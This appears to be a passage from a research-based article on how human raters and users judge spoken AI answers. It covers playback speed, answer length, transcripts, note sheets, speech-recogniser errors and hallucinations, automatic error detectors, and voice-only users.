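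A pause the listener controls is more useful because she can put it where she needs it. A rater who stops the recording right after "one tablet every six hours" has time to work out that this makes four a day. She still has to remember the limit, but she doesn't have to do the arithmetic while listening to the next sentence.

### Faster playback

Speeding up the answer means the listener has to remember things for less time. At one and a half times normal speed, the two doses would be just over two minutes apart instead of 3.2. But she also has less time to understand each sentence.

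In *Learning in double time* (Murphy, Hoover and colleagues, 2021), 231 students watched two lectures of 13 and 14 minutes at one of four speeds, without pausing or taking notes. They took tests straight afterwards and about a week later. Another 123 students took the tests without watching the lectures, and said which speed they normally used and which they thought best for learning.

| Speed | Correct straight away | Correct after a week | Students who usually use it | Students who think it best |
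|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 65% | 59% | 15% | 42% |
| 1.5 times | 60% | 54% | 60% | 49% |
| 2 times | 62% | 53% | 23% | 8% |
| 2.5 times | 55% | 50% | 3% | 2% |

Only the difference between normal speed and 2.5 times was statistically reliable. That difference is larger than it looks, because students who hadn't watched the lectures still got 41% right. Watching at normal speed therefore added 24 percentage points to the immediate score, while watching at 2.5 times added only 14. The lecture slides may have helped at high speeds, although most of the answers appeared only in the speech.

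Playing an answer twice at double speed takes as long as playing it once at normal speed. Murphy and colleagues compared these two approaches using video and found that watching twice at double speed was no better than watching once at normal speed. The second viewing helped only if students saved it until just before a test a week later. Raters usually judge an answer straight after listening, so this advantage is of little use to them.

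Other studies differ on how much speed matters. A later meta-analysis of 24 studies found that the faster a lecture played, the more test scores fell, according to IFLScience's *Watching videos at higher speeds may save time*. But *The Effect of Playback Speed and Distractions on the Comprehension of Audio* (Chen, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reported that playback at 2.5 times normal speed did not impair test performance. Its experiments included material without pictures. A moderate increase is probably safe for simple material. None of these experiments tested whether people could catch errors.

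Fast playback may also make it harder to hear which words the speaker stresses. Silveira (2026), in *How does our visual mind retain information through our ears*, played part of an audiobook to 24 adults at normal speed, 1.4 times or 1.8 times. Their answers to factual questions held up fairly well, but speed had more effect on their answers to questions that depended on intonation or stress. This is only weak evidence, because so few people listened at each speed. The effect could still matter for checking spoken answers, since stress helps listeners notice small changes of wording, such as "up to" in place of "at least".

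### What people like and what helps them check

Developers who set speaking pace by listeners' preferences will probably choose fast speech. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues, 2026), 455 people heard a customer's remark and then two synthetic voices giving the same reply. Half chose the voice that sounded more like a real person, and the other half chose the agent they would rather talk to. Both groups tended to favour faster speech and fewer pauses between clauses.

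The researchers compared existing voices and didn't vary the pace of any one voice, so listeners may have preferred the quicker ones for another reason. The replies were also short, at 8 to 30 words and typically about six seconds. Listeners had almost nothing to remember and nothing to check, so a pause only delayed the end of the reply.

People who have to judge spoken content sometimes want pauses. In *A Mixed-Method Analysis of Text and Audio Search Interfaces*, Vtyurina, Clarke and colleagues (2020) asked 36 people in a laboratory to pick the most and least useful of five search results, which they either read or heard in a synthetic voice. One participant wanted a short pause between the source and the summary because the two were hard to tell apart. Seven found the monotonous voice hard to follow.

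Listeners may like the variation in pitch that they also need, since those in Girard and colleagues' study preferred to talk to agents whose pitch varied more. But people don't always choose what they think is best for them. Of the students Murphy and colleagues surveyed, 42% thought normal speed was best for learning, but only 15% usually used it.

Vtyurina and colleagues describe an experiment by Chuklin and colleagues in which people found spoken answers more informative when the voice slowed down and rose in pitch for the key phrase. An assistant could speak quickly for most of an answer and slow down for doses, dates and conditions. This seems a sensible compromise, but people who find an answer more informative may not be better at noticing its mistakes.

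### Shorter and simpler answers

A shorter answer gives the listener less to remember and less time to forget it. In 2024, Cho and colleagues tried two ways to make models' answers suit listeners. They wrote instructions based on the rules of radio journalism, such as giving each idea its own sentence, putting the subject first and avoiding too many names and numbers. They also trained two small open models, OLMo and Falcon, on their 20,000 pairs of answers that people had listened to and compared.

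When the researchers combined the instructions, some sample answers and the training, listeners rated the new answers as good as or better than the original model's in 76.2% of comparisons. Ties count as successes, so a change that made no difference would also score above 50%. For GPT-4, which the researchers couldn't train, instructions and sample answers raised the figure to 88.3%.

The table shows how the answers changed. The ease score is the standard Flesch Reading Ease score, in which higher numbers mean easier text.

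| Model | Words before | Words after | Ease before | Ease after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, all methods | 211 | 96 | 51 | 52 |
| Falcon, all methods | 45 | 51 | 50 | 70 |
| GPT-4, instructions only | 182 | 37 | 53 | 75 |

At 150 words a minute, GPT-4's average answer fell from 73 seconds to 15. Falcon's answers became slightly longer but much simpler, and listeners still preferred them to the originals, so they weren't just rewarding brevity. These models are old, but Broukhim and colleagues' listeners in 2026 didn't rate longer answers lower either.

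The best length also depends on what the person wants to know. Vtyurina and colleagues describe studies in which longer summaries of on-screen search results helped people who wanted information but hindered people looking for a particular website. Trippas and colleagues found that the length people preferred for spoken summaries also depended on the kind of query.

The main objection to short answers is that they may leave out the reasons, conditions and sources a listener needs to judge whether the answer is right. Cho and colleagues asked listeners which answer they preferred, but didn't test whether they could find errors in it. Suppose a model shortens the tablet answer to "Take one tablet every six hours with food." This is easy to follow, and removing the daily limit also removes the contradiction. But if the limit was correct, the advice is as dangerous as before, and a listener without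 medical knowledge can no longer detect the problem. The radio rule against too many numbers could easily lead to this kind of cut.

In Vtyurina and colleagues' laboratory study, 32 of the 36 participants said they considered the source when judging a search result. Fourteen complained about sentences that broke off before giving important information, and one said of a scientific result that it looked promising, "but then it cuts off". Nobody complained about the same cuts in the written results.

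Short clips can also be mentally demanding. The spoken search results lasted only 11 to 29 seconds, but the median rating for mental demand was 55 out of 100 for listening, compared with 32.5 for reading. Listeners' choices agreed with Google's ranking slightly less often than readers' choices did, although both picked the top result as the most useful about equally often.

Putting related claims together is often better than removing one of them. "Take one tablet every six hours, but no more than three in 24 hours" takes about six seconds to say. Some listeners will still miss the contradiction, but they no longer have to remember the limit for three minutes. Assistants could be designed to answer this way. But a developer who wants to know how people judge a model's usual answers can't rearrange or shorten them for the test, because the raters would then be judging different answers.

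### Answers in steps

Cho and colleagues also instructed the model to split answers with many steps across shorter turns, without leaving anything out. The model gives the first three to five steps and asks whether the user is ready for more. This suits the eight safety steps for replacing a ceiling light, because the user can turn off the circuit before she hears how to test the wires and only has to remember the steps she is about to carry out.

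Dividing an answer is riskier when its parts depend on one another. Someone who stops after the first four steps won't hear that she should test the wires for voltage. In the tablet answer, the limit and the schedule might end up in different turns, with the user's questions between them. The assistant should state limits and warnings in the same turn as the instructions they apply to.

The question between turns can also help the listener check the answer. Listeners have to work out the total to answer "How many tablets a day is that?", whereas they can say yes to "Shall I go on?" without remembering anything. According to *Speeding lectures to make time for retrieval practice* (2024), short tests during a recorded lecture appear to improve scores on tests of its content and to affect how much people's minds wander. In that study, adding tests and speeding up the lecture had largely separate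 effects, so a developer could make up some of the time questions take by playing the answer a little faster.

An assistant is unlikely to ask about a mistake it hasn't detected, so in a rating task the developer should write the questions. She should also play the same recorded parts to every rater. Otherwise one rater may ask for more detail while another stops early, and they will be scoring different answers. But with fixed recordings and questions, she can't learn how well the assistant handles a real conversation.

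## Transcripts, notes and written summaries

To replay the right sentence, a rater has to remember roughly where it was. With a transcript, she can look for it.

### What a transcript restores

A transcript lets a rater reread the answer, see its length, search for a word, and put two distant claims side by side. In the tablet answer, a search for "hours" would find both the limit of three tablets in 24 hours and the schedule of one every six hours, even if she remembered neither. She would still have to notice that they conflict, and people miss many errors in text.

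Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CHAIN-OF-TALKERS (COTALK)*, compared reading with listening in a setting close to rating work. Their project collects detailed descriptions of satellite images, and each annotator adds to what earlier ones said. To decide whether annotators should read or hear these earlier descriptions, the team had eight people answer five questions per image in both formats. A language model wrote the questions, which covered the beginning, middle and later parts of each description and became progressively more detailed.

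Readers took 55.2 seconds and got every question right, while listeners took 70.2 seconds and got 94% right. The gap between readers and listeners was wider for complicated scenes, such as cities and industrial sites. Listeners replayed the audio 2.2 times on average, although the paper also prints the same figure for readers.

The result fits the idea that looking back is quicker in text, but eight people is a very small sample, and descriptions of car parks and tennis courts differ from medical advice. The questions also tested what a description said, not whether it was true. In the main project, annotators read earlier descriptions with the image in front of them and rarely corrected anything. Shen and colleagues think the descriptions were mostly accurate, but the annotators may also not have checked them carefully.

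In *Beyond Transcripts*, Chaparala, Thebaud and colleagues (2026) used longer recordings, asking people to summarise 13 telephone conversations of about five minutes each from either the audio or an accurate transcript. For each conversation, a language model listed the key facts from all the summaries and counted how many each summary contained. Summaries written from transcripts contained 38% of the facts, compared with 19% for those written from audio. Listeners did worse even though they could replay any part of the recording as often as they liked.

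The audio summaries were also about half as long, with roughly as many facts per word. Listeners may have remembered less, or they may have found it too tedious to go back for more details. Either explanation gives developers less reason to expect that raters will use a replay button to check details.

### Adding text to speech, and speech to text

The question of whether listeners do better if they also get the text is easy to confuse with whether readers do better if they also hear it.

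Raters of spoken answers are already listening, so the more relevant comparison is between speech with text and speech alone. *Verbal Redundancy in Multimedia Learning Environments* (Adesope and Nesbit, 2012) combined 57 studies of learning, mostly with college students. People learned more from speech and text together than from speech alone. The advantage appeared when learners knew little about the subject, when they could not control the pace and when there were no pictures. A rater who hears an unfamiliar answer once, from an assistant without a screen, meets all three conditions.

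Some researchers expect the opposite result because of the redundancy effect, in which presenting the same words in two forms takes up working memory without adding information. Yue, Bjork and Bjork (2013) wrote that on-screen text identical to the narration appears to impair learning. The presence of pictures probably explains much of the disagreement, since someone reading captions can't look at a diagram at the same time. A transcript could therefore distract listeners from a map or chart that comes with a spoken answer.

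For the second question, Clinton-Lisell's 2023 meta-analysis combined 30 studies of 1,945 people, all comparing reading alone with reading while listening.

| Who set the pace for people who only read | Gain from adding speech (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The reader | 0.06 | −0.07 to 0.19 |
| The experimenter | 0.41 | 0.13 to 0.70 |

Speech helped when readers could not set their own pace, perhaps because they could see only a little text at a time and had trouble looking back. It made no reliable difference when they could set their own pace. Whether the voice was human or synthetic also made no reliable difference. Struggling readers seemed to benefit more, but few studies tested them.

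A rater who only has to check facts can therefore work from the transcript alone, which is quicker than listening. Playing the audio at the same time might make her less careful. In two of the studies Clinton-Lisell reviewed, people who read while listening were less likely to go back over the material than people who only read.

### When to show the transcript

A developer can show the text during the answer, after it, or only when the rater asks.

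Live captions help most with words that are hard to make out. *Multimedia Design for Learning*, an overview of 29 reviews, found that captions on second-language videos were among the changes that improved learning most. But captions that disappear after a line or two are nearly as transient as speech. If the text stays on the screen, a fast reader may finish well before the voice does and judge the answer without listening to the rest.

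If the rater gets the transcript after the spoken answer, she has to listen first, but the transcript may then help her less because she has already formed an opinion. Chaparala and colleagues tested this by having people revise their summaries after getting the other format.

| How people produced the summary | Key facts included |
|---|---|
| From the transcript | 38% |
| From the transcript, then revised by the same person with the audio | 38% |
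| From the audio | 19% |
| From the audio, then revised by the same person with the transcript | 28% |
| From the audio, then revised by someone else with both | 26% |
| From the audio, then revised by someone else with only the audio | 41% |

People who got the transcript late made up about half of the difference. They may have been reluctant to rewrite a finished summary, and a rater who only has to change a score might be more willing to revise.

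The last row is surprising because a second listener without a transcript did better than a second person who had one. Chaparala and colleagues suggest that using the recording and the transcript at once overloaded people. However, a different group of annotators, with shorter training, produced many of the revised summaries, so the transcript may not explain the difference. The result still suggests that a second careful listener can be a good substitute when no transcript exists.

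Showing the transcript only on request interferes least with listening, and the developer can record when raters ask for it. But as with replay, raters who haven't noticed a problem have little reason to ask.

For quality ratings, it is usually best to show all raters the transcript after they have listened and given a first score. A user who has to approve something important should see the text on screen from the start, because her opinion of the voice isn't needed.

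### Separate scores for sound and content

A rater with a transcript may stop judging the speech. When Chaparala and colleagues gave people the audio after the transcript, they changed only about 1% of what they had written. That was reasonable for a summary of facts, but a rater who gives the audio as little weight may miss a rushed warning, a mispronounced drug name or a cheerful voice delivering bad news.

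The developer can avoid this by asking for two judgments.

1. The rater hears the answer without any text and scores how it sounded, including its clarity, pace and tone.
2. The system saves that score so that she can't change it later.
3. She gets the transcript, with the recording still available, and scores whether the answer is correct, complete and consistent.
4. She marks any place where the recording and the transcript differ.

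Different people could also do the two jobs, which would stop a pleasant voice from influencing the score for content.

The developer then has to decide how much each score counts. If one answer gets 80 for sound and 40 for content, and another gets 60 and 90, the first has the higher weighted average only if sound counts for more than 71% of the total. If raters give just one overall mark, as they did for the speech-editing model described earlier, each of them chooses a weight that the developer never learns. An average is also unsuitable for dangerous errors, because an answer that recommends an overdose should fail however good it sounds.

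If raters also give an overall score before and after reading the transcript, the change in score roughly measures what they missed by ear. Reviewing an answer a second time can itself lower the score, so the developer should compare these raters with others who hear the answer again without a transcript.

### Notes and lists of key claims

Jurors also have to judge long stretches of speech, and courts differ on whether they may take notes. Mock jurors who take notes generally recall more of a trial and answer questions about it more accurately. In one experiment, 192 people eligible for jury service heard a two-hour recording of a lawsuit against a chemical company, and those allowed to take notes performed better. These experiments suggest that people can take notes without losing track of what they hear, although a trial is much longer than any likely AI answer, and jurors decide who should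 win rather than look for contradictions.

Shen and colleagues cite average speeds of 161 words a minute for speaking and 53 for typing. A rater who types at that speed can record only about a third of an answer spoken at 150 words a minute, and she has to choose what to record before she knows what will matter. A rater hearing the tablet answer could easily leave the daily limit out of her notes because it sounds routine.

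A note sheet with spaces for quantities, conditions and sources would make that less likely. She can write "Max 3 / 24 h" in a few seconds and still see the limit when she hears the schedule. The sheet also changes how she listens, so developers shouldn't use it when they want to know what ordinary users would notice.

Alternatively, the developer can provide a written list of key claims. Adesope and Nesbit found that people learned better when the screen showed key terms from the narration than when it showed every word. For the tablet answer, the list might include these lines:

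- Maximum: three tablets in 24 hours
- Schedule: one tablet every six hours

The two claims are now next to each other in the list, so a rater can compare them very easily. But a list that leaves out the limit hides the fault, just as a shortened answer does.

AI systems leave out a lot when they summarise. Chaparala and colleagues asked four of them for summaries about as long as those written by people. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, included 64% of the key facts, and the worst, a small Llama model, included 30%. Newer models probably do better, but any short summary leaves something out. A list for raters should therefore copy every number, condition and named source word for word, with a link to that moment in the recording. The model that gave the answer shouldn't be used to select which of its claims to check.

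### When the transcript is wrong

Developers get transcripts in two main ways, which are prone to different errors. In some systems, a model generates the answer as text and a synthetic voice reads it aloud, so the transcript is the text the voice was given. In others, a speech recogniser transcribes the audio.

A rater who reads only the script of a spoken answer would miss the voice's mistakes in any language. In *Lost in Speech*, Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues (2026) turned news articles into synthetic speech in English, Russian and Kazakh. A fluent speaker checked 120 of the Kazakh recordings and judged that 38% differed from the text in some major way. Synthetic voices are much better in widely spoken languages.

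Recognisers make their own mistakes, and the usual measure of accuracy can hide the important ones. The word error rate is

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words in the correct text. If a recogniser drops the word "not" from a 600-word answer, the error rate is 1/600, or 0.17%. That looks excellent, though the advice now means the opposite. In Aristombayeva and colleagues' English recordings, the rate was 7.3%, which would be about 44 errors in 600 words. They removed digits before calculating it, so the figure says nothing about numbers written as digits.

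Speech recognisers can also invent text. Frieske and Shi (2024), in *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, define these inventions as fluent, coherent output unrelated in meaning to what the speaker said. In one of their examples, a recogniser transcribed a sentence about a Captain Lake as a conversation between Annabel and her Aunt Rachel. Invented text may read well, unlike an ordinary mishearing, which often looks odd on the page.

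Koenecke and colleagues used OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips of people talking, many of whom had the language disorder aphasia. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained entire phrases or sentences that nobody said, and 38% of these invented passages were harmful, for instance because they implied violence or false authority. The problem was worse for speakers who paused for longer.

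Speech recognisers invent text much more often when a recording contains no speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) describes a test by Barański and colleagues in which a version of Whisper produced text for 40.3% of recordings without speech. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports rates of 25% to 29% for three newer recognisers on recordings of noise, and 4.5% for a system trained to recognise when the sound is too uncertain to transcribe. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues cut Whisper's rate from 87% to 27% on their own test recordings by adjusting its internal signals, but this slightly increased errors on real speech.

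A clear synthetic voice should cause far fewer invented words in a transcript than noise does. Silence can still cause them, so a developer who adds long pauses to help listeners should transcribe the version without those pauses.

Even a perfect transcript leaves out how the words sounded. *Summarizing Speech* (2025), a survey of research on speech summaries, notes that most human evaluations in that field use only transcripts and so ignore intonation and pauses. If a spoken "fifteen" sounds like "fifty," the transcript will still show "fifteen," and the reader won't know that a listener could have misheard it.

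### What voice products document

TechRadar's *ChatGPT's voice mode just got a major upgrade* describes a live transcript in ChatGPT's voice mode that also lets users review earlier messages. Users who can see the screen no longer have to rely on hearing an answer only once.

OpenAI's developer documentation warns that the transcript of the user's speech comes from a separate recogniser and may differ from how the voice model interpreted the speech. It advises developers to treat the transcript as "a rough guide". A rater who uses it to judge whether an answer fits the request may therefore be reading a different request from the one the model interpreted. The warning doesn't apply to the transcript of the model's answer.

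When a user interrupts, the transcript may include words she never heard, because the system produces audio faster than it plays. OpenAI says that cutting off the audio deletes the text transcript, to keep unheard text out of the conversation. In *RealTime API interruptions don't properly trim the transcript*, a developer complained that he expected to get back just the part the user had heard, and didn't. That is one person's report, but anyone rating interrupted calls should check where the audio stopped, or they could credit a model for a warning the caller never heard.

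### Automatic checks

Once an answer is in writing, developers can use AI systems built to find errors in text. These systems are useful but miss some errors.

Checking speech is harder. Aristombayeva and colleagues used language models to insert fabrications, contradictions and subtler distortions into news articles. They produced 12,013 samples as text, synthetic speech and transcripts from speech recognisers. AI detectors had to identify altered articles without seeing the originals or looking anything up.

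Detectors trained for the task did fairly well, usually better on the original text than on transcripts. One of them, ReMBERT, scored 0.86 out of 1 on the original English text and 0.82 on the transcripts. In Kazakh, where the transcripts had far more errors, its score fell from 0.88 to 0.78. Of five general-purpose models without special training, only one did better than always giving the more common answer, and it did so on transcripts. Some gave the same answer every time. All five were small, so stronger current models may do much better. Aristombayeva and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether audio or transcripts work better, because the two tests used different samples and some models may not have processed the whole recording.

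They also had a model rewrite truthful Russian articles without changing any facts. ReMBERT flagged 35% of the human-written versions as altered, but all of the rewrites. It had learned to recognise machine-written prose, which makes it useless for sorting good AI answers from bad ones. A second detector did better, but it still flagged 59% of the rewrites, compared with 22% of the human-written versions.

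A developer might instead give an AI system both the recording and the transcript and ask whether they match. Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, shows why this can fail. He gave models short recordings with transcripts in which he had changed one detail, such as a number, a time or a "not". He then asked about that detail, telling the models to answer from what they heard and warning them that the transcript might be wrong.

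| Model | Followed the wrong transcript over the audio | Followed the wrong text over a correct text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.6% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.9% |

Both models could usually answer correctly from the audio alone, so failure to recognise the speech doesn't explain the result. Telling Gemini that someone had deliberately corrupted the transcript cut its error rate from 19% to 3.8% in English and Japanese. Having it transcribe the audio before answering raised the error rate to 33%. These models are old, but the safer method doesn't depend on how good the model is. The developer can have a recogniser transcribe the audio without seeing the script, use an ordinary program to compare the transcript with the script, and ask a person to listen wherever they differ.

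### People who cannot look at a screen

Blind users can often use a transcript with a screen reader. Drivers can't safely use one, and people listening to a speaker without a screen have nowhere to read it. For these two groups, the assistant has to offer some of the same help in speech. The following options are proposals based on the evidence about memory, and researchers have not tested them on long AI answers.

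The assistant can say at the start how long the answer will take and how many parts it has, since listeners can't see its length. At the end it can repeat the critical values together: "The limit is three tablets in 24 hours. The schedule is one every six hours." Hearing the two claims close together makes them easier to compare. The assistant should take the values from the original answer, because composing a new summary might correct one of them without the listener knowing. Unlike an air traffic controller checking a read-back, the listener doesn't need to know the right values to notice that two of them conflict.

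Spoken search would let a listener ask, "What did you say about the number of tablets?" The system could find every matching sentence in the transcript and play those parts of the recording. She would need to remember only the topic, not the figure or when it was mentioned. But if the speech recogniser had misheard a key word, the search could miss the sentence she needs.

When an answer is too complicated to check by ear, the assistant can wait to ask for approval until the user can read it. If a driver likes a spoken proposal for three flights and two hotels, the assistant could send the details to her phone and book nothing until she has read them. Prices may rise in the meantime, so the assistant might place a free hold where one is available. Asking her to read everything first would be tiresome, and it makes little sense for a dental appointment she can easily cancel. The wait is worthwhile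 for a purchase she can't reverse, or for medicine instructions she won't need until she gets home.
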